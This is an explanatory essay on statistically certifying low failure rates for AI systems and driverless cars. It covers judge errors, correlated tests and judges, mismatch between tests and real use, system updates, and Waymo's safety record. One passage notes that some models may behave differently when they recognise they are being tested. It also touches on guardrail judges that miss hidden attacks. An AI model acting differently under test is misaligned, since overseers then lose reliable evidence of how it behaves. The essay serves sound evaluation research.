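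Rarer sub-cases may come to light only after certification, when the system is used far more than it was in testing. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two more recalls in late November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Human drivers learn about both situations, so a certifier could have listed them as strata in advance. It is harder to foresee every form they can take, such as an officer who holds up a hand to stop a car and then turns away to direct someone else.

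## What if the judge of agreement makes mistakes?

All the counts so far assume the reference is right, but sometimes it is wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Anyone who scored the car against that answer would have recorded an agreement.

Comparing the system's action with a human's is especially unreliable. The two may differ harmlessly, for example when the human brakes where the car would have changed lanes, or they may match because both made the same mistake.

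A reference can also be too narrow. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the reference recorded only whether an answer repeated a particular false claim, while automated judges looked for any error. People reviewed 25 answers that the reference labeled as avoiding the claim but a judge had flagged. None was a clear false alarm. The judge had found a different, genuine error in 22 cases, the reference label was wrong in two, and one was unclear.

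### From flags to failures

A judge can pass a failure or flag an acceptable action. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable actions it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the observed disagreement rate is

d = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term covers real failures and the second covers false alarms. Suppose a system fails in 0.01% of uses, and its judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million uses there are 100 failures, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable actions. The observed disagreement rate is 0.108%, almost eleven times the true failure rate, and about 93% of the flags are false alarms.

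Real judges can do even worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the automated judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. On a set of test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were genuine. The company then changed some of the judge models, softened their instructions, and required several "fail" verdicts in a row for many kinds of failure. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were genuine. Requiring repeated verdicts reduces false alarms, but it also gives the judges more chances to miss a real failure.

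Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

p = (d + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, the correction recovers the true failure rate of 0.01% only if the certifier knows the specificity almost exactly. A certifier who believed the specificity was 99.91% would estimate a failure rate of 0.023%, and one who believed it was 99.89% would get a negative rate. Humans would have to check about 384,000 acceptable cases to estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points. With a perfect reference, 29,956 clean trials would be enough to certify the system at a threshold of 0.01%.

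*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when checking whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

When flags are rare, it is simpler to have humans check all of them. In the example, this takes about 1,080 checks per million uses and removes the false alarms, leaving only the missed failures as a problem.

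### Missed failures widen the bound

Suppose a system completes n trials and the judge flags no failures. The chance that a trial produces a flagged failure is Se × p, so the rule of three limits Se × p to 3/n. The limit on the failure rate itself is therefore

p ≤ 3 / (n × Se)

If the judge catches only 80% of disagreements, the bound for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. With such a judge, certifying a system at a threshold of 1% takes 373 clean trials instead of 299. The same bound holds if the judge also raises false alarms, provided humans correctly dismiss them.

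One way to estimate a judge's sensitivity is to plant failures and count how many it catches. MagicSchool wrote between 12 and 79 severe failures for each kind of problem, and its final judges caught all of them. With 12 out of 12 caught, the sensitivity could still be as low as 73.5%, which would widen the bound by 36%. With 79 out of 79, it could be as low as 95.4%. Rohlfs and colleagues caution that these figures do not estimate the share of real failures caught, because the planted ones were deliberately unambiguous.

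Kaur asks for a similar check on tests that try to make a model misbehave. Testers should first try their procedure on a model known to be capable of the harm, because finding no harm means little if the procedure would have missed it.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two raters each flag 1% of cases, but never the same ones. They agree on 98% of cases without ever agreeing on a failure. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

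κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two raters who each flagged 1% of cases at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa here is −0.01.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two language models under attack. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The table shows four of the judges. Agreement and most of the kappas are calculated from the judges' errors.

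| Judge | Agreement with the human | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.7% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 92.3% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the human on 95.4% of replies, more than OpenAI Moderation did. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human almost equally often, but the classifier missed seven times as many harmful replies. With the classifier's sensitivity of 56%, a run of 520 prompts with no flagged replies would give an upper bound of 1.02% on the rate of harmful replies.

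Some of the gaps reflect different ideas of harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Other gaps are plain errors, such as flagging refusals because they mention bombs. One annotator assigned all the human labels, and another might have judged some cases differently.

Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common failures are. The judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the cases are failures, but only 0.14 when one in 10,000 is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids kappa for the related reason that it mixes up how common errors are with how closely they are related. A certifier learns more from seeing sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the number of real failures used to estimate sensitivity.

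Cases that a judge declines to assess also matter. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four language models as judges of human rights violations, and three of them missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Under one prompt, Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every false alarm. Its safety filter also refused to judge many of the replies that were violations. Dropping such refusals from the record would remove some of the cases a certifier most needs to count.

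### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a few of them with many verdicts from a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. In one example, the judge correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and about 200 human labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. This may be enough to compare chatbots, but ten percentage points is a thousand times a threshold of 0.01%.

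The human labels can also be used without a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge gave a more precise estimate. By their condition for when a judge helps, it must be much more accurate when failures are rare. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time if half of the answers are wrong, and about 99.99% of the time if one in 10,000 is.

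Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test directly whether a failure rate is below a threshold. They calculate the share of cases the judge would flag if the failure rate were at the threshold, then lower that share to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge. In the running example, the judge would flag 0.108% of cases at the 0.01% threshold and 0.100% for a perfect system. Even if the certifier knew the judge's error rates exactly, a perfect system would need about 457,000 judged uses to have an even chance of passing. They demonstrate the method at a threshold of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, and acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

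They found that another method, prediction-powered inference, often passed more of the good systems. It takes the judge's average score and adds the average gap between human and judge scores in the labelled sample. But Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the cases under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids that bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

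A judge's error rates may change when the system it judges changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Fiedler also found that applying one model's correction to both can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. A certifier who updates a system should measure the judge again on the new version's output.

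### Certified limits on missed attacks

A certifier can also limit a judge's miss rate directly. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, studied language models that screen requests or replies and block the dangerous ones. They tried different instructions for the judge and kept only those whose Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of missed attacks was below a chosen limit. Among these, they chose the instructions that let through the largest share of harmless traffic.

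Their first method writes 20 sets of instructions in advance and corrects for testing all of them. In four of twelve settings, none of the 20 could be certified. A second method uses limited feedback from the certification results to write better instructions, and it produced a certifiable set in all twelve. On one set of attacks hidden in outside text, a judge certified to miss at most 10% of attacks missed 1% in the final test and let through 78% of harmless cases. With the limit relaxed to 30%, the second method's judge missed 18% and let through 89%.

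These limits of 10% to 30% apply only to attacks, so they can be compatible with a threshold of 0.01% across all requests. A judge that misses 10% of attacks lets through 0.01% of requests if one request in 1,000 is an attack, but 10% if every request is. Certifying a miss rate of 0.01% on attacks alone, with 20 candidate instructions and 90% overall confidence, would take about 53,000 labelled attacks, compared with 51 for a limit of 10%. Both figures assume that the judge misses none of the labelled attacks.

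The certificate assumes that future attacks resemble the labelled ones and that the attacker does not adapt. Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker try up to 100 versions of each attack. The judge certified at 10% still missed no more than 7%, while a judge whose instructions came from an ordinary optimiser missed 80%. This result is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover repeated attempts.

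### Judges that fail together

Adding a second judge seems an obvious way to catch more failures. If two judges each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. In general, if they miss shares m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of failures get past both judges. If the judges always miss the same failures, 20% get past both, and the second judge catches no additional failures.

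Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They compared 15 open models, reading their judgements from their answers and from their internal activity. With one way of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate judges therefore matters more than choosing judges from different companies.

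They also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. Each model classifies a claim and its opposite as true or false, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models classify both claims as true, both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses cases where both models classify the false claim as true and the true one as false.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges would have done so less than once. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Humans disagree about many of the items, so the judges may do better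 on clear-cut failures.

The pattern also appears on questions whose right answers are less open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so they may not be more independent judges.

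Sophisticated ways of combining votes help little. The Dawid-Skene algorithm and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent judges.

### Where to spend human checks

Checking the flagged cases shows how many flags are genuine, but not how many failures the judge missed. In the running example, humans check every flag in a million uses and find 80 failures. A system with 1,000 failures and a judge with a sensitivity of 8% would also produce 80 genuine flags and about 1,000 false ones. The two examples differ only in their unflagged cases, which include 20 failures in the first and 920 in the second.

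Some checks must therefore go to unflagged uses, but random checks are inefficient when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that missed failures make up less than 0.01% of unflagged uses, we would have to check 29,956 of them at random and find no failures. Certifying the system without a judge would take just as many checks.

Humans can work more efficiently by checking more of the cases where a miss seems likely, such as those on which two judges disagree, and then weighting the results. Suppose a second judge doubts 10,000 of the unflagged uses, and humans check 1,000 of these and find two failures. Each checked case represents ten, so the estimate is 20 missed failures among the 10,000. If humans also check 1,000 of the remaining 989,000 or so and find none, those could still contain nearly 3,000 failures. Targeted checks find failures with less work, but they provide little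 protection against failures that both judges miss.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used this kind of weighted audit. Two people labelled replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided, and settled their disagreements together. The researchers had predicted that the judge would be at least 90% accurate, with a kappa of at least 0.8. After weighting, its accuracy was 88.0% and its kappa was 0.52.

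Without the weights, such samples can mislead. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 replies with a clear label, or 78%, but this does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary replies. Human checkers should also label each reply before seeing the judge's verdict. The form used in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards the judge's.

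The certifier should keep some of the budget for changes to the judge. When Pu, Li and colleagues revise a grader's instructions in *RUBRICWORLD* (2026), they test the change on fresh answers to check that it corrects enough old errors and introduces few new ones, because a gain in overall accuracy can hide new errors. The judge may also change without the certifier's involvement. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to confirm that the answers had not become worse.

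## What if the tests are alike or differ from real use?

Even with a judge that never errs, every bound so far assumes that the trials are independent, that the test cases match real use in variety and proportions, and that the system does not change after testing. In practice, all three assumptions are usually false to some degree, and a clean record is then weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

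### Trials that resemble one another

People who write test prompts often reword one idea several times. Like ten passes of the same delivery van, ten versions of a prompt provide less evidence than ten unrelated trials. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss in 1965 with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the intra-class correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variation in results that lies between groups. When ρ is 0, results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and when ρ is 1, every trial in a group has the same result. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

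Suppose the 520 prompts of AdvBench came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect would be 1.9, so the 520 prompts would provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to 1.1% by the rule of three, and the model would no longer meet a 1% threshold.

Measured correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions. The correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the test was equivalent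 to about 130 independent questions.

Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject and found a median correlation of 0.001 but a median design effect of 1.88. Adding trials to the same group also soon stops helping. The formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a group with correlation ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent trials. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand rewordings of one prompt are worth fewer than ten unrelated prompts.

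When groups differ in size, Kish's advice was to use the average size for m. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that this understates the uncertainty if the correlation is positive, because large groups contain more pairs of similar trials. The correct m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of trials. If half of the 52 families had two prompts and half had 18, the average would still be ten, but the correct m would be 16.4, and the effective sample size would fall from 274 to 205.

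The design effect gives only a first approximation here, because it describes how much an average varies, while the bound after a clean run depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each family's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. The correlation determines how much the rates differ between families. The certifier then finds the average failure rate at which all 52 families would be clean 5% of the time. In this example that rate is 0.82%, so the bound based on the effective sample size was too pessimistic.

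The bound also depends on how the correlation is spread across families. If one family in ten always gave ten identical results and the other families were fully independent, the correlation would still be 0.1, but the bound would be 0.63%. In a similar example from Noonan, 1,000 text records were worth 217 independent ones for estimating the median score and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

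The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because all the results are the same. The tester has to use a value from a similar system that did fail sometimes, or assume the worst and count each family as one trial. With 52 families, the worst-case bound is 5.6%, ten times the usual figure.

If nobody recorded which prompts belong together, software can group them by meaning. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found more clustering than chance would produce in all 15 sets of prompts they examined. On four sets of attacks, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their correction gives every cluster equal weight, which stops an attack with many rewordings from dominating the result but assumes that all clusters matter equally in real use.

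A useful test report would therefore list the families and their sizes, state the assumed correlation, and give both the ordinary exact bound and a beta-binomial one. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is valid only for a whole number of independent trials.

### When more clean tests stop helping

Correlation can be much more damaging if it runs through the entire series of tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns: the failure rate, and the chance that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the first. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

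Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can matter. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers software that has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0047%. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the limit rises to 10%. These limits are worst cases, based on the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, and are not estimates of the likely failure rate.

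Under the same cautious assumptions, more clean tests can reduce confidence. Suppose the assessor believes the software fails about once in 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of a million clean results is about 0.005%. But a million clean results would be unsurprising if all the tests were easy in the same way, or if the program checking them could not detect failures. As the clean run grows, these explanations become more likely.

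Clean tests don't undermine confidence in this way if the software may have no faults at all, but confidence still has a ceiling. An assessor who starts with a 70% probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation can never be more than about 93% confident, from clean tests alone, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A few scattered failures followed by a very long clean run can eventually justify more confidence than no failures, because the failures show that the tests can detect faults.

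According to Salako and Zhao, independence can be a reasonable assumption when a system is rarely called on and both it and its surroundings reset between uses. The assumption is harder to justify for a car's successive decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented log of six consecutive decisions by a car's safety monitor. The distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres in about half a second, so counting the decisions as six independent trials would overstate the evidence. To reduce dependence between trials, testers can restart the system and vary the conditions. They can also plant failures to check whether the judge catches them.

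### Prompts, responses and sessions

A published count is hard to interpret if the numerator and denominator refer to different things. Kaur found an example in the model card for Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. Four of the 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. As a rate per prompt, this is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

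But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many were harmful. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four flagged prompts led to problematic responses in about half of its samples, so responses to the same prompt were probably correlated.

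Which rate to use depends on the claim. The rate per response predicts how often ordinary users will receive something harmful. If a user can keep pressing "retry", the share of prompts that produce a harmful response at least once in five tries is more relevant.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users. If these came from 41 scenarios with 100 sessions each, and sessions in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 376 independent sessions. If each session had its own scenario, they could provide as much evidence as 4,100 independent sessions.

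*Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that taking more samples per prompt reduces uncertainty about the prompts already in the test, but not about how the model would respond to other prompts. Repeated ratings from one automated judge can also add little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the main benchmark. Testers should report the number of scenarios, prompts, responses and ratings separately, and count failures in the same unit as the trials.

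### Tests that differ from use

Even thousands of independent trials can't bound the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to the cases that will occur. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in one language, which accounts for 0.001% of test prompts but 99% of prompts in use. A random test of 520 prompts would show no failures 99.5% of the time, yet the model would fail in 99% of uses. Kaur gives the general form of this counterexample, in which failures are confined to a region that makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use.

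Test results can still bound the failure rate in real use if there is a limit on how much more common any case is in use than in the test. If no case is more than ten times as common, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. The bound after 520 clean prompts would then be 5.7% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar public benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

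The setting matters as well as the prompts, so a test in one setting can't certify another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than when developers used the model without them.

If the certifier knows what share of real use each kind of case makes up, reweighting can correct the proportions, as when separate bounds for ambulances and other vehicles gave a new bound outside a hospital. But if a kind of case was never tested, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%. Suppose a car completes 8,000 trials on dry roads and 2,000 in rain, all without a failure. In use, 60% of trips will be dry, 35% rainy and 5% snowy. Dry and rainy trips together add less than 0.1 percentage points to the upper bound on the overall failure rate, but snowy trips add the full 5 points. Ten times as many trials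 on dry and wet roads would still leave the bound at about 5%.

Reweighting also assumes that each kind of case is as difficult in use as in the test, which would be false if "rain" meant drizzle in the test and downpours in use. The share of each kind of case in future use is also uncertain, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) allows the shares to be probability distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses an interval to measure how well a test matches expected use, because limited data can't establish the true pattern of use.

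A mismatch can be useful if it makes the test harder. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes a stress test in which the cases most likely to cause failures are more common than in use. If everything else is the same, the failure rate in use can't be higher than in the test, so the upper bound on the failure rate from the test still applies. But the tester has to be right about which cases are most likely to cause failures.

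Testing a random sample of ordinary use doesn't bound the risk from users who search for failures. A phrase that defeats a model's safeguards might appear in one ordinary prompt in a billion, but someone who discovers it can use it every time and tell others. If failures are more common, a user can find one just by trying repeatedly. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

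Some models may also act differently when they recognise a test. Kaur points out that all the results could then depend on one strategy the model uses for tests, so more trials of the same sort would add little. This resembles Salako and Zhao's extreme case, in which a clean run of any length is compatible with a bad system. Making tests look more like real use can help only if the model can no longer tell the two apart.

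Before relying on a bound, a tester can sample cases from supervised real use and compare how often each kind of case appears there and in the test. The tester should report which settings and safeguards were active, list any kinds of expected use that were not tested, and count attempts to break the system separately.

### Changes after the tests

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's (2025) mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that this is normally false but still finds the calculation useful. A safety claim that doesn't hold even in the best case, where all the old evidence remains relevant, certainly goes too far.

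Updates can make a system worse, as when a software release led Waymo's cars to drive around stopped school buses. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safeguards around a model can also change without the model changing, so a test done before the change doesn't fully test the system in use afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and a changelog entry from two days later mentions a change in how some safeguards behave.

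The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because a small change seldom makes old evidence worthless. But it's hard to say how much less the evidence is worth after the change. They suggest arguing that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and stating how confident the assessor is in that claim.

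The argument is strong when the change only adds an independent safety monitor, because the new system should fail only where the old one did. It is weaker for a bug fix, which may introduce another bug. It is weaker still for a completely new system built by better methods, because those methods improve systems on average but may not have improved this one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers have long used the records of older systems in this way, mostly for mechanical systems, and that software makes it harder.

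*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence might carry over when the same car moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, the assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.

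After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little. Most of the confidence comes from the initial 80%. The drop from 14% to 9% doesn't by itself justify being 90% sure about summer, because summer may bring more cyclists or other hazards that are rare in winter.

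New users, like a new season, can make real use differ from the tests. If a chatbot has been tested mainly on programmers' questions and a school then adopts it, the old record still shows how it answers programmers, but children will ask different things.

After a software update, a tester can sometimes replay recorded inputs through the new version. If it takes the same action every time, it has effectively passed the same trials, and the old bound applies unchanged. This assumes that use has not changed and that the developers did not tune the new version on those recordings. If an action differs, someone has to judge the new action. This is difficult for a car because a different action would have changed what happened next. Salako and Muhammad note that simulation can estimate the outcome, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

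They also describe logging the software version and operating conditions with every decision. A certifier can then discard only the trials that a change affects. Without the log, nobody can tell how many of the clean trials involved the current version.

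## How much driving shows that a driverless car is safe enough?

Driverless cars have a large public record of acting without a human to check them, and human drivers are an obvious standard for judging that record. But human drivers seldom kill anyone relative to how far they drive. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher. Google's self-driving cars (later Waymo's) had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

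### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial and use the formula for a run with no failures. They calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it must drive to measure its fatality rate. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving.

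Showing a modest improvement on human drivers takes even longer. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the mileage is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The value 1.645 means that a fleet only as good as human drivers has at most a 5% chance of being declared safer. The value 0.842 means that a fleet with the rate λ has an 80% chance of passing. If the fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles.

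The same formulas work for injuries and crashes:

| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

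The figures in the last row depend heavily on the assumed improvement. A fleet with a death rate only 5% below that of human drivers would need 215 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. A more lenient standard also reduces the miles needed. If a regulator would accept a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, a fleet whose true rate is 20% below the human rate could qualify after about 2.8 billion miles.

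Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release, though some statisticians reply that other evidence can reduce the mileage needed.

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as much as the imagined fleet. Even at that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. Waymo also drove most of its miles while running a public taxi service, so most of the evidence came from the use that a certificate would have had to permit in advance.

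### Deaths in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, according to its Safety Impact hub website. If nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in the RAND report.

But fully driverless cars have been involved in fatal collisions. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first to January 2025. That September, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park. The rider landed in front of another vehicle and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

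The hub has no separate category for fatal crashes, but includes them among crashes that cause a "serious injury or worse". Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer of these (94.82%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies that it had three, against about 58 expected for human drivers. The fleet has therefore probably been in two or three fatal crashes. With two, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and with three it is 2.9. Two fatal crashes are also consistent with a true rate as low as 0.13 per 100 million miles.

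The national death rate is a poor match for these figures because it counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, rather than vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, offers a closer comparison. In four of the five areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers might have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

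A fleet with that human rate would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it does not meet the usual 95% standard. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a useful comparison of fatal crashes.

This crash belongs in the comparison even though the motorcyclist hit the Waymo, because the figures for human drivers also include those who were hit through no fault of their own. Dropping such crashes from only one side would bias the comparison.

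### Why milder outcomes settle sooner

Serious crashes are about ten times as common as fatal ones for human drivers in these cities, and crashes with any injury are much more common still. Detecting a difference between a driverless fleet and human drivers therefore takes far fewer miles for these crashes than for fatal ones.

By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles. The published percentages imply three serious crashes over that distance, compared with about 50 for human drivers. A fleet that averaged 7.75 such crashes over the same distance would have a 5% chance of having three or fewer. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is therefore 7.75/220.6, or 0.035 serious crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.23 on Waymo's hub.

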